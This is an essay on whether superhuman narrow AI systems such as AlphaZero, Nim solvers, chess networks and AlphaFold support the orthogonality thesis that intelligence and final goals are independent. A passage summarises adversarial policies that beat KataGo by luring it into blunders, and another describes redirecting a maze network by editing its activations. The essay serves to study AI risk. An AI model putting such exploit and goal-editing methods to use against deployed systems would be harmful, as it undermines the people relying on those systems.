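# Do superhuman narrow AI systems show that intelligence and goals are independent?

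## What is claimed, and what would an existence proof of it have to show?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Its core is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent agent might care about human welfare, or only about the number of paperclips in the universe, and no one could tell which from its intelligence alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in 2012. It comes up mostly in arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), many of which need the premise that a machine could be far more capable than any human and still want something harmful or pointless.

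Nobody can inspect the goals of a superintelligence, an agent that vastly outdoes humans in nearly every field, but people can inspect narrow systems, which are competent only within one task or a small family of tasks. Chess programs beat every human player, other programs predict the shapes that proteins fold into, and some learn to score points in a video game through a loophole the designers never noticed. People chose the objectives of these systems freely, or specified them badly, and the systems became extremely good at achieving them anyway. Some writers therefore treat them as existence proofs, since a single example of a combination of intelligence and goals shows that the combination is possible. Whether a chess program is an example of the right combination depends on what exactly the thesis claims.

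### Intelligence as skill with means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Each point on a graph with these axes represents a logically possible agent with a certain level of intelligence and a certain goal. His examples of goals are deliberately odd: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

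Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding effective means to a given end. He distinguishes this from rationality, because some philosophers build more into that word. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan superbly around his preference and so be intelligent in the instrumental sense. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the longest early defence of the thesis, would prefer the word "efficiency".

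A critic could object that defining intelligence as instrumental skill wins the argument by definition, because nobody who spends a life on paperclips deserves to be called intelligent. Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article he edits with others, that the choice of word doesn't change what the agent can do. If a paperclip maximiser can build a shell around a star to collect its energy, people face the same problem whether or not they call it intelligent. That seems right for safety, but evidence for the thesis is then evidence only about instrumental skill, and leaves open whether a fully reasonable being could want paperclips.

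The definition also specifies that the goals are "final". An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares final goals to drivers' many destinations and instrumental goals to the fuel stops that almost all drivers make. Capable agents may well share instrumental goals such as gathering resources or cooperating with others, but that is no evidence against the thesis, which concerns final goals. Armstrong makes the same point about cooperation, arguing that an AI that is good at cooperating would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

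The thesis goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth, including moral truths, without gaining a new motive. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it, and he lists three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. A highly intelligent agent might not acquire the particular beliefs that motivate action. Or someone might build a powerful optimiser so alien that nothing in it corresponds clearly to human belief or desire. Many of today's narrow systems look more like this third case than like a person with unusual desires.

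### Which goals, and at what cost

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the intelligence of the agent that has them. An agent that wants to be much less efficient might start out brilliant, but it will not stay brilliant for long, and it is hard to see how it became brilliant in the first place. The same goes for an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of its own more intelligent successor (roughly, a true sentence that the successor cannot prove). Armstrong sets aside all such goals, as well as goals that are too complex to use. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what it wants.

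His remaining, restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom allows similar exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do not rule out goals about paperclips, sand grains or chess.

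Armstrong also drops the idea that intelligence and goals "vary freely" in any dynamic sense, which would be hard to define, and asks only which agents could exist. Anyone can make a clever agent stupider, so less intelligent agents are easy to produce, and the dispute is about highly intelligent ones. People who want an existence proof therefore cite superhuman systems, because sceptics wouldn't dispute anything that follows from a mediocre chess program.

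Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines an alien who credibly offers humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and they would remember to eat and to do useful research. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people, or a superintelligent version of them, would be if they were working for the money. The agent's mind needs no blind spot or distortion to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

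The tractability condition in this formulation rules out some goals. Yudkowsky excludes the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because nobody could achieve it. Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent could have a logically impossible goal, since mathematicians have occasionally tried to prove classical logic inconsistent. They disagree less than they seem to, because Armstrong is asking whether an agent can have such a goal, while Yudkowsky is asking whether it can be good at achieving it.

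Yudkowsky is careful not to make the strong form true by definition. "Tractable" covers only the search for actions that bring about the outcome. He says it would count against the thesis if an agent had special trouble keeping a goal, or designing successors that share it, whenever the goal was something other than kindness to all sapient life. Evidence could therefore contradict the strong form, but a chess program can provide only limited evidence about it. The program seeks checkmate without any delusion about the importance of chess, which fits the strong form. But it never evaluates whether chess is worth playing, so it never faces the difficulty that would test the strong form.

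### Possible, buildable, likely

People use the phrase "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible.
- Human beings could build such agents, if they can build highly intelligent agents at all.
- Among the agents that in fact come to exist, goals will be uncorrelated with intelligence.

Bostrom asserts only the possibility claim. He notes that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might not find it easy to give it a goal of their choosing. Armstrong argues for possibility and then for buildability, but he admits that he does not prove the second. For buildability, he concludes only that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have.

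Whether capability and goals are correlated in the systems people build is a separate question from which combinations are possible. The name of the thesis suggests the third reading because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Suppose every laboratory able to build a very capable system wanted it to be helpful and succeeded in making it so. Every very capable system would then be helpful, but a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would be just as possible as before. Conversely, goals might vary widely among the systems people build even if some goals were impossible for a very capable system to have, for a reason nobody had discovered.

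Recent writers mostly distinguish the readings. *Instrumental Convergence* uses separate sentences for what a superintelligence could pursue "in principle" and for the wide and unpredictable range of goals that current methods produce "in practice". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously, saying that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a forum essay that opposes the thesis as people commonly use it, fully accepts "logical orthogonality" but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the expectation that crude goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition.

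Existing systems bear directly on the first two claims, because if engineers have built a superhuman agent with some goal, such an agent is possible and people can build it. The same system is poor evidence about whether intelligence and goals are correlated, because it isn't a random sample of possible agents. Researchers picked chess and video games largely because a program can keep score in them. The goals of today's narrow systems mostly reflect what their makers found interesting, profitable or easy to measure.

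### What one instance can settle

The restricted thesis is that, for every permitted goal, there is a possible agent that is highly intelligent and has that goal as a final goal. To deny it is to hold that there is at least one permitted goal that no highly intelligent agent could have as a final goal.

A single competent agent with a given goal is therefore enough to refute the claim that no competent agent could have a goal like that. Yudkowsky calls positions of that kind "inevitabilist". One example is that any AI, however people build it, will end up pursuing only its own survival. Another is that any AI set to making paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and come to value all sapient life. Each is a claim about all agents, so one real exception refutes it. But a single agent supports the thesis itself for only one value of *g*, and no finite list of systems covers the endlessly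 many possible goals.

The thesis requires at least one suitable agent for each goal among all possible designs, so it is also consistent with a particular design being unable to take on a particular goal. Yudkowsky's example is a variant of AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent. The variant can care about its own sensory data but would be hard to adapt to caring about diamonds in the world.

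Armstrong distinguishes two ways of opposing the thesis for superintelligent AI. Convergence is the view that every superintelligence of human design would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the view that such systems cannot have goals from certain large categories. An agent whose goal falls outside the small set refutes Convergence. An example refutes Incompleteness only if its goal belongs to one of the excluded categories, so a defender can claim that the excluded goals are ones nobody has tried yet.

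Armstrong spells out what that retreat commits someone to. Anyone who holds that no efficient real-world agent can have goal *G* must also hold that a society desperate to build such an agent would fail even after a million years of well-funded work, and that neither training by reward nor evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he described his aim modestly, as getting people who assume that a smart AI would find the right morality to offer positive arguments for that assumption instead of treating it as the default. Examples can help with that by shifting the burden of proof onto whoever says that the next goal is the impossible one.

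Yudkowsky also argues from numbers alone, without examples. He considers all the minds that a million bits could specify. The claim "some mind has property P" then has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chances to be true. He admits that this argument is exceptionally generic, since P could be anything. The greater weakness is that the chances are not independent. Infinitely many right-angled triangles are possible, but none violates Pythagoras's theorem, because one fact about triangles rules out every exception. Similarly, if a hidden necessary connection ties high intelligence to certain goals, no mind will be an exception, however many minds are possible. An actual instance is stronger evidence because it shows that no such connection exists for that goal at that level of competence.

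Human beings are the oldest examples of intelligent minds with differing goals. Armstrong begins with scientists, whom he takes as the stereotype of high intelligence, and finds that their morals vary widely: Darwin was humanitarian, von Braun amoral, and Newton vindictive. Scientists have general, reflective minds, which chess programs lack, but the range of human goals is narrow. Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but have nearly identical brains, and concludes that all human minds form a small, tight cluster among the possible ones. People are therefore examples of general intelligence with only a limited range of goals. Machines can have much stranger goals, but the older ones lack general intelligence.

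### When does a program have a goal?

An existence proof also needs the system itself to have the goal in question. A thermostat may have no goals, even though the company that makes it does. Armstrong calls the question of whether a system has a goal very tricky, and adopts an informal test under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

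The test is easy to apply to a game-playing program, but it is too generous, because a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released inside would also pass. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung uses a stricter idea taken from Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a goal when ascribing that goal to it is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. This notion is deflationary, meaning that it requires no deeper mental state behind the behaviour. It still excludes a table, which does nothing, and a pocket calculator. The calculator gives correct answers, but calling correctness its goal doesn't help anyone predict it, since there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. The marble presumably fails too, as gravity already explains its behaviour. A chess program passes, because an opponent can often anticipate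 it best by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error, often pass as well.

The chess example shows a gap between this notion and the thesis, which concerns final goals. Capturing the queen is a means to winning, and a good program will pass up the capture if it sees checkmate elsewhere. An observer can tell means from ends only by watching which things the system gives up to get others across many situations, and a system that plays only one game faces only one kind of situation.

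Dung distinguishes minimal goal-directedness from a more demanding kind, in which the system represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose. In what he calls habitual control, the system has only learned which actions tend to succeed in which situations. Both can produce superhuman play. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

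Another mistake is to confuse having the wrong goal with lacking skill. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, describes a crude chess program that loses to mediocre players. Its goal is to win, but it plays badly. The thesis requires that a system's goal and its skill at achieving that goal can be assessed separately. If an observer inferred the goal from whatever the system brought about, every system would be perfectly competent at its own goal and the thesis would be trivial. Independent evidence of the goal is therefore valuable, and the way engineers train these systems seems to provide it.

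### The argument from trained systems

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number, and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers in future. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. It is a common kind of training objective, which is any quantity that training pushes a system to increase or decrease. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the program chooses an action in each situation.

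Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), builds the most explicit argument from such systems to the orthogonality thesis. He thinks an opponent has to show that certain final goals are a precondition for having, or for learning, certain problem-solving abilities. Current AI research, he suggests, gives some reason to believe the opposite. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Engineers train most leading AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning. This includes commercial language models, which go through a round of it after their initial training on text.
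2. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, the system learns to optimise a reward function that people specify from outside.
3. If such a system has goals in the deflationary sense, and the same sense will fit more powerful systems later, then the reward function determines its final goal.
4. For more or less any reward function, engineers can train a system to become excellent at optimising it.
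5. So in trained systems, the final goal and the skill at reaching it are independent.
6. What holds for these systems also holds for a system able to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks.
7. So the orthogonality thesis holds for superintelligent systems, if people create them by reinforcement learning.

Dung claims only that the argument gives "some reason" to accept its conclusion, and he acknowledges several weak points. Step 4 can fail, for example when rewards are so sparse that a beginner almost never receives one and the system has nothing to learn from. Step 2 does not fit every method, and the argument may not extend to systems that learn purely from labelled examples, because some philosophers deny on principle that those systems have goals.

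Step 3 is weaker than its place in the argument suggests, because a system need not have its training objective as a goal. Training selects a policy that scored well in training, and that policy might be tracking something that merely accompanied the reward. This weakens the claim that people can install whichever goal they choose more than it weakens the possibility claim, since a skilled system with a goal nobody intended still combines skill with an arbitrary goal.

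The disputed step is the sixth, from narrow competence to general competence. Armstrong reserves the term "artificial intelligence" for algorithms that achieve goals in varied and general situations. A program that only plays chess would not count, so its success would not strictly be an instance of his thesis. Müller and Cannon (2022) object that an agent with general intelligence could also reconsider its goals. Yudkowsky acknowledges a related gap in the theory. The simplest formal models of agents with arbitrary goals cannot modify themselves, so these models alone do not rule out the possibility that self-reflection would undo orthogonality, though he sees no hint of that in later work on reflective agents.

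Dung leaves the sixth step open. He raises the possibility that only some reward functions can train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. In that case, broad ability would constrain the reward, and through it the goal. A game score has been enough to produce a superhuman player of that game, but no number of game-playing programs can settle whether a comparably simple reward could produce an agent that also runs a company and does original research.

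## What do game-playing programs show?

Given only a score at the end of each game, a program that starts by moving at random can learn to play better than any human. Dung's argument depends on engineers being able to train programs this way with almost any score. Games are convenient for testing this because people can change the aim of a game without changing the board or pieces.

For most of the history of computer chess, it was hard to separate a program's skill from its aim. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the human world champion in 1997, judged positions by features that human experts had worked out by hand. Programs of this kind score features such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. These features help a program win at chess, but many of them would mislead a program with a different aim. AlphaZero has no such handmade features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at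 the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) as a program that is given only the rules and learns everything else by playing against itself. This design makes it unusually easy to see where its aim is specified.

### How AlphaZero learns to win

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, which serves as an initial guess about which ones to explore. The second, *v*, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. Before training, the network's internal settings are random, so both outputs are useless.

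The search improves on the first guess by exploring imagined continuations of the game. DeepMind used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 800 of these explorations for each move during training. At every position along the way, the search picks the move *a* for which this sum is highest:

Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier explorations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention. *Chess AI* (2021) writes it out in full:

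U(s, a) = C(s) × P(s, a) × √(Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + c<sub>base</sub>) / c<sub>base</sub>) + c<sub>init</sub>

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum under the root counts the tries of all moves from that position. C(s) controls how much the search explores and grows slowly with N(s), the number of visits to the position. Suppose the search has made 100 tries from some position, and the network gave one move a probability of 0.4. The move's bonus is 4 × C(s) if the search has never tried it, but only 0.4 × C(s) if the search has tried it nine times. In the second case, whether the search returns to the move depends much more on how well the move has turned out.

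When the search ends, the share of tries each move received gives a new list of probabilities, **π**. This list is usually a better guide than **p** because it accounts for what might happen next. In training, AlphaZero chooses its move at random according to these probabilities so it sees a variety of games, and in matches it plays the move with the most tries.

AlphaZero plays both sides of each training game to the end, and the final position then receives a score *z* of −1, 0 or 1. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the following quantity, known as the loss:

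l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network's evaluation was far from the actual result. The term −**π** · log **p** is smallest when the network's initial move probabilities match those produced by the search. The remaining term only discourages extreme parameter values. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games, and the better search produces better targets for the network. This cycle repeats for hundreds of thousands of steps.

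AlphaZero plays for checkmate because of the rule that converts a finished game into a value of *z*; the formula itself does not include checkmate. The search applies the same rule when a line it explores reaches the end of the game, so it can use the real result instead of an estimate. Everything else follows from these scores. The network learns from them which positions are good, its evaluations guide the search, and it then learns to suggest the moves the search prefers. If DeepMind had swapped the scores for winning and losing, the same code would have trained a program to get itself checkmated against an opponent trying to do the same.

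Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the full evaluation of AlphaZero in 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's own earlier Go program. Training took about nine hours for chess, twelve hours for shogi and thirteen days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

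*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. "General" describes the method. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings, but trained a separate copy for each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested in *AlphaZero*, their announcement of the results, that the algorithm could potentially master any game of perfect information, in which nothing is hidden from the players. They also conceded that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

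AlphaZero is one training procedure that produced three narrow systems. That supports Dung's premise about reward functions, though less than the variety of games suggests. The aim in all three games is to beat an opponent, and the games differ mostly in their boards, pieces and moves. A cleaner test would keep the board and moves the same and change only what counts as success.

### Changing what counts as success

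DeepMind later ran something close to that test, for unrelated reasons. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) asked whether small rule changes could make draws less common in professional chess. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants with the same settings, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied the games. Eight of the variants change which moves are legal. For example, one forbids castling and another lets pawns move sideways.

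The ninth, "Stalemate=win", does not change which moves are legal. Stalemate is a position in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. In modern chess it is a draw, so a player who is far ahead tries to avoid it. In this variant, the player who forces stalemate wins.

After training under the new rule, AlphaZero forced stalemates, which ended 37.2% of the games that had a winner. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this figure is inflated, because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could just as well have given checkmate. That habit also bears on the question of goals, because it shows that AlphaZero treated stalemate as no worse than checkmate under the new scoring, even though stalemating a beaten opponent turns a win into a draw under the old one.

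Training with this slightly different aim changed the rest of its play only slightly. On a measure of how far opening play departs from classical chess, Stalemate=win scored about 2.6, the lowest of the nine variants, while the variant in which pawns can move sideways scored about 24. The estimated value of a rook fell from 5.6 pawns to 4.8, presumably because an extra pawn wins more endgames when the defender can't escape through stalemate. Kramnik judged the rule's overall effect to be minor.

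Another variant shows how closely AlphaZero's play followed its score. In "Self-capture" chess, players may take their own pieces, and AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen in positions it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues explain that nothing in its training rewarded a quick win. A human player would find the move absurd, but AlphaZero lost nothing it had been trained to value.

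The researchers did not formally measure how strong the nine programs were, because there were no other strong players of these variants to test them against. They assumed that the programs were about as strong at their variants as AlphaZero is at ordinary chess, since the rule changes were small, and Kramnik's analysis of the games supports that. But the experiment shows only a small change of aim, because a player trying for stalemate as well as checkmate is still trying to trap the enemy king.

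In losing chess, also known as antichess or giveaway chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their own pieces. Fairy-Stockfish, a free program derived from Stockfish, plays many such variants and lets users define new ones in a configuration file. Its package page lists Antichess, Giveaway and Losers among the supported games. According to the page, the program performs slightly worse than more specialised engines because it covers so many variants. *Chess Variant Engines*, a directory of these programs, rates it the strongest open-source engine in many variants.

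This evidence is informal. Losing chess also isn't a pure reversal of ordinary chess, because players must capture whenever they can, which changes the legal moves as well as the aim. But Fairy-Stockfish does add to the evidence from AlphaZero. It descends from the hand-built tradition of chess programming, in which the search looks for the line of play with the best score. Such a search works as well for a player trying to lose pieces as for one trying to keep them, as long as someone supplies a suitable way of scoring positions.

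### The same moves for opposite aims

In Nim, the effect of reversing the aim is small enough to work out by hand. Two players start with several heaps of objects. On each turn, a player takes one or more objects from a single heap. Whoever takes the last object wins in normal play and loses in misère play.

In normal play of Nim, a player can find the right move by writing the heaps in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against good play. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are written as 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by making every count even. The only move that does this is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

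In misère play, the winning move is the same as in normal play until a player is about to leave only heaps of one object. From then on, the players can only take single objects in turn, so the result depends on whether the number of heaps left is even or odd. The player who shrinks the last large heap decides this by either leaving one object in it or removing it entirely. In both versions, the player who follows the even-column rule gets this choice. If all the columns are even and any heap is large, at least two heaps must be large, so the opponent cannot get rid of all the large heaps in one move.

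Suppose the opponent replies to the first move by taking the whole heap of 5. That leaves heaps of 1 and 4, and the two aims require different moves for the first time.

| Heaps | If taking the last object wins | If taking the last object loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | reduce 3 to 1 | reduce 3 to 1 |
| 1, 4 | reduce 4 to 1 | remove the 4 |

In normal play, reducing 4 to 1 leaves two single objects. The opponent takes one and the player takes the other. In misère play, removing the 4 leaves one object, which the opponent has to take.

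In Nim, the same opening move can be good whether the player wants to take the last object or avoid taking it, so someone who saw only that move could not tell which the player wanted. A program that plays Nim by searching through every continuation can be switched from one aim to the other by changing only the score for taking the last object, so its skill and its aim are about as separate as they could be.

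Nim is an unusually easy case, however, and reversing the aim can make a game far harder to analyse. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have had a complete theory of normal play for impartial games, in which each position is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size. Plambeck and Siegel explain in *Misere quotients for impartial games* that misère play seemed to have no natural counterpart to this theory, because most misère games hardly simplify at all. The lecture notes *Misère Games and Misère Quotients* call misère games in general "vastly more difficult". According to the survey *Advances in losing*, papers on normal play outnumber papers on misère play by perhaps fifty to one, even though non-mathematicians tend to prefer the misère version. The survey also identifies some "tame" games that do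 play like Nim.

In the usual theory, two positions count as equal only if swapping one for the other never changes the winner, whatever other game is played alongside. Plambeck and Siegel made progress by requiring this only when the other game comes from a limited family, which makes many more positions equal and some games solvable. But *Finite Cardinalities of Misère Quotients* (2026), which builds on their work, still describes misère games as much harder to understand than normal ones.

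Misère games are a counterexample to the claim that an agent could be equally good at every goal, but not to the strong form of orthogonality, which allows some goals to be harder than others. The extra difficulty of misère play comes from the games, so a mathematician paid to win would face the same difficulty as a program with no other aim. One piece of evidence against the strong form would be a misère game that people could learn to play well for money, but that no agent could play well if it wanted to win for its own sake. Nothing in the theory of these games suggests that such a game exists.

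### Where a trained network keeps its aim

The aim of a program that searches through Nim is easy to identify because it is a line of code. AlphaZero's scoring rule is also a line of code, but training has spread its effects across millions of parameters in the network. What a network can show about whether intelligence and goals are independent depends on whether it has a goal of its own or only habits that earned good scores in training.

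AlphaZero as a whole does well by Dung's more demanding standard of goal-directedness. Its evaluations represent how valuable positions are, its simulation of the rules represents what each move leads to, and its search combines them. But its designers coded the search by hand. The network can still propose moves without the search, and it might do so purely by recognising familiar patterns.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, an engine inspired by AlphaZero, looks ahead even without search. The network processes each square separately and passes information between squares, so they could look for information about future moves on the squares where those moves would happen. They found that the network's activity on some of these squares had an unusually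 large effect on the move it chose, and that some components carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, which predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

For these results, the researchers chose tactical puzzles with a single best line, which favour look-ahead because they are hard to judge without considering future moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead varies a lot between positions. In some cases the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it considered several possible lines.

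Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same methods to what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general estimates of which moves tend to be good, can override look-ahead. So the network is a mixture of Dung's two types, because it does some planning but also has habits that sometimes override the plan.

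All of this concerns how the network finds ways to reach a goal. An experiment on another network came closer to locating a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that navigates mazes containing a piece of cheese. Some of its channels, which are grids of internal values that roughly match the layout of the maze, track where the cheese is. The researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in these channels with values from a second maze. This changed the network's behavior only when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, in which case the network acted as though the cheese were there.

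The experiment shows that the network uses this information to steer, and that people can redirect it without retraining. It is less clear that they changed its goal. If someone convinces a hungry man that the cheese is in the cellar, he goes there, but he still wants cheese. The edited values could work like a false belief about where the cheese is, without changing whatever makes the network seek it. To fully change the goal, an edit would have to make the network seek something else while it still correctly registered where the cheese was.

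The same study also found that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. This complicates the simplest version of the existence proof, in which each trained system pairs one level of skill with one final goal. The network's competing tendencies still aren't evidence that competence favours any particular goal, since they came from training in the same mazes as the skill.

### How far "superhuman" goes

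An existence proof also requires the skill to be real, and AlphaZero's match results are strong evidence that it is. But "superhuman" describes a program's results against the opponents it has played, and those results can hide serious weaknesses.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared superhuman play with perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. They trained their own AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, which both have exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns biting off part of a rectangular grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. The Connect Four program matched the solver on 78.5% of its moves over 60 games, but it made at least one mistake in every game, usually within the first few moves. The Chomp program matched the solver on only 61% and 47% of its moves on two slightly oblong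 boards. In the games they examined on square boards, it found the winning move whenever one existed.

Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded agreement with the solver. On the larger oblong board, all 60 games became perfect, and on the smaller one 34 did. The Connect Four program improved to 85%, but still never played a perfect game. Each program still had the goal of winning the same game, but it learned from better information. These results show a limit on what training by reward alone can achieve, and therefore on Dung's premise about reward functions. They don't count against the thesis itself, because it allows a particular design to be bad at a particular goal, and the solvers play the same games perfectly.

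Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same method worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had never faced in training, and human experts could learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

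Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had been trained to defend against the attack, and the central weakness remained. The extra practice had not given KataGo whatever understanding of the position it needed to counter the attack.

Like the crude chess program in Dung's example, KataGo seems to have the right goal but lack some of the skill, and it would be wrong to conclude that it secretly wants something other than to win. Under this attack, though, assuming that KataGo wants to win is a poor way to predict its next move, and on the deflationary view the goal is real because that assumption helps predict what KataGo does. The goal is therefore clearest in the kinds of position where KataGo's skill is reliable.

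The adversaries are a stranger example of skill with a chosen aim than KataGo itself. Their training rewarded them for beating KataGo, and they became extremely good at that without becoming good at Go in general. KataGo's own skill also had a gap that nobody could see from its results against ordinary opponents. Anyone who extrapolates from such systems to general intelligence is relying on a kind of competence that can fail in unfamiliar positions, even when the system has the complete rules of the game.

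## What do protein-structure predictors show, if they pursue nothing?

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is as far ahead of unaided humans at its task as game-playing programs are at theirs, but it has nothing comparable to a game to win. Before counting it as evidence that intelligence and goals are independent, as the orthogonality thesis claims, we have to ask whether it has any goal.

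### What AlphaFold computes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of AlphaFold. The program's main input is the protein's amino acid sequence, but it also uses the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and, where they exist, the known structures of a few relatives. The related sequences help because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. The program predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable the prediction is at each amino acid.

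DeepMind first trained a network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes that researchers have determined by experiment. That network then predicted the structures of about 350,000 more proteins. The final version drew three quarters of its training examples from these predictions and the rest from the archive, and its training treated both as correct answers. The main part of the loss compares the predicted structure with the true one from many points of view. Each amino acid has its own small coordinate frame. The training code lays one predicted frame over the matching true frame, measures how far every predicted atom then lies from its true position, and repeats this for all the other frames. If d<sub>ki</sub> is the error of atom *i* when frame *k* is aligned, the loss is, up to a constant factor:

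mean over all k and i of min(d<sub>ki</sub>, d<sub>max</sub>)

The cap d<sub>max</sub> stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the loss. Using local frames penalises atoms that are misplaced relative to their neighbours. It also penalises mirror images, which comparing distances between atoms would miss. Smaller terms in the loss train the network to fill in hidden parts of the related sequences and to estimate its own accuracy.

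In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a blind test on protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

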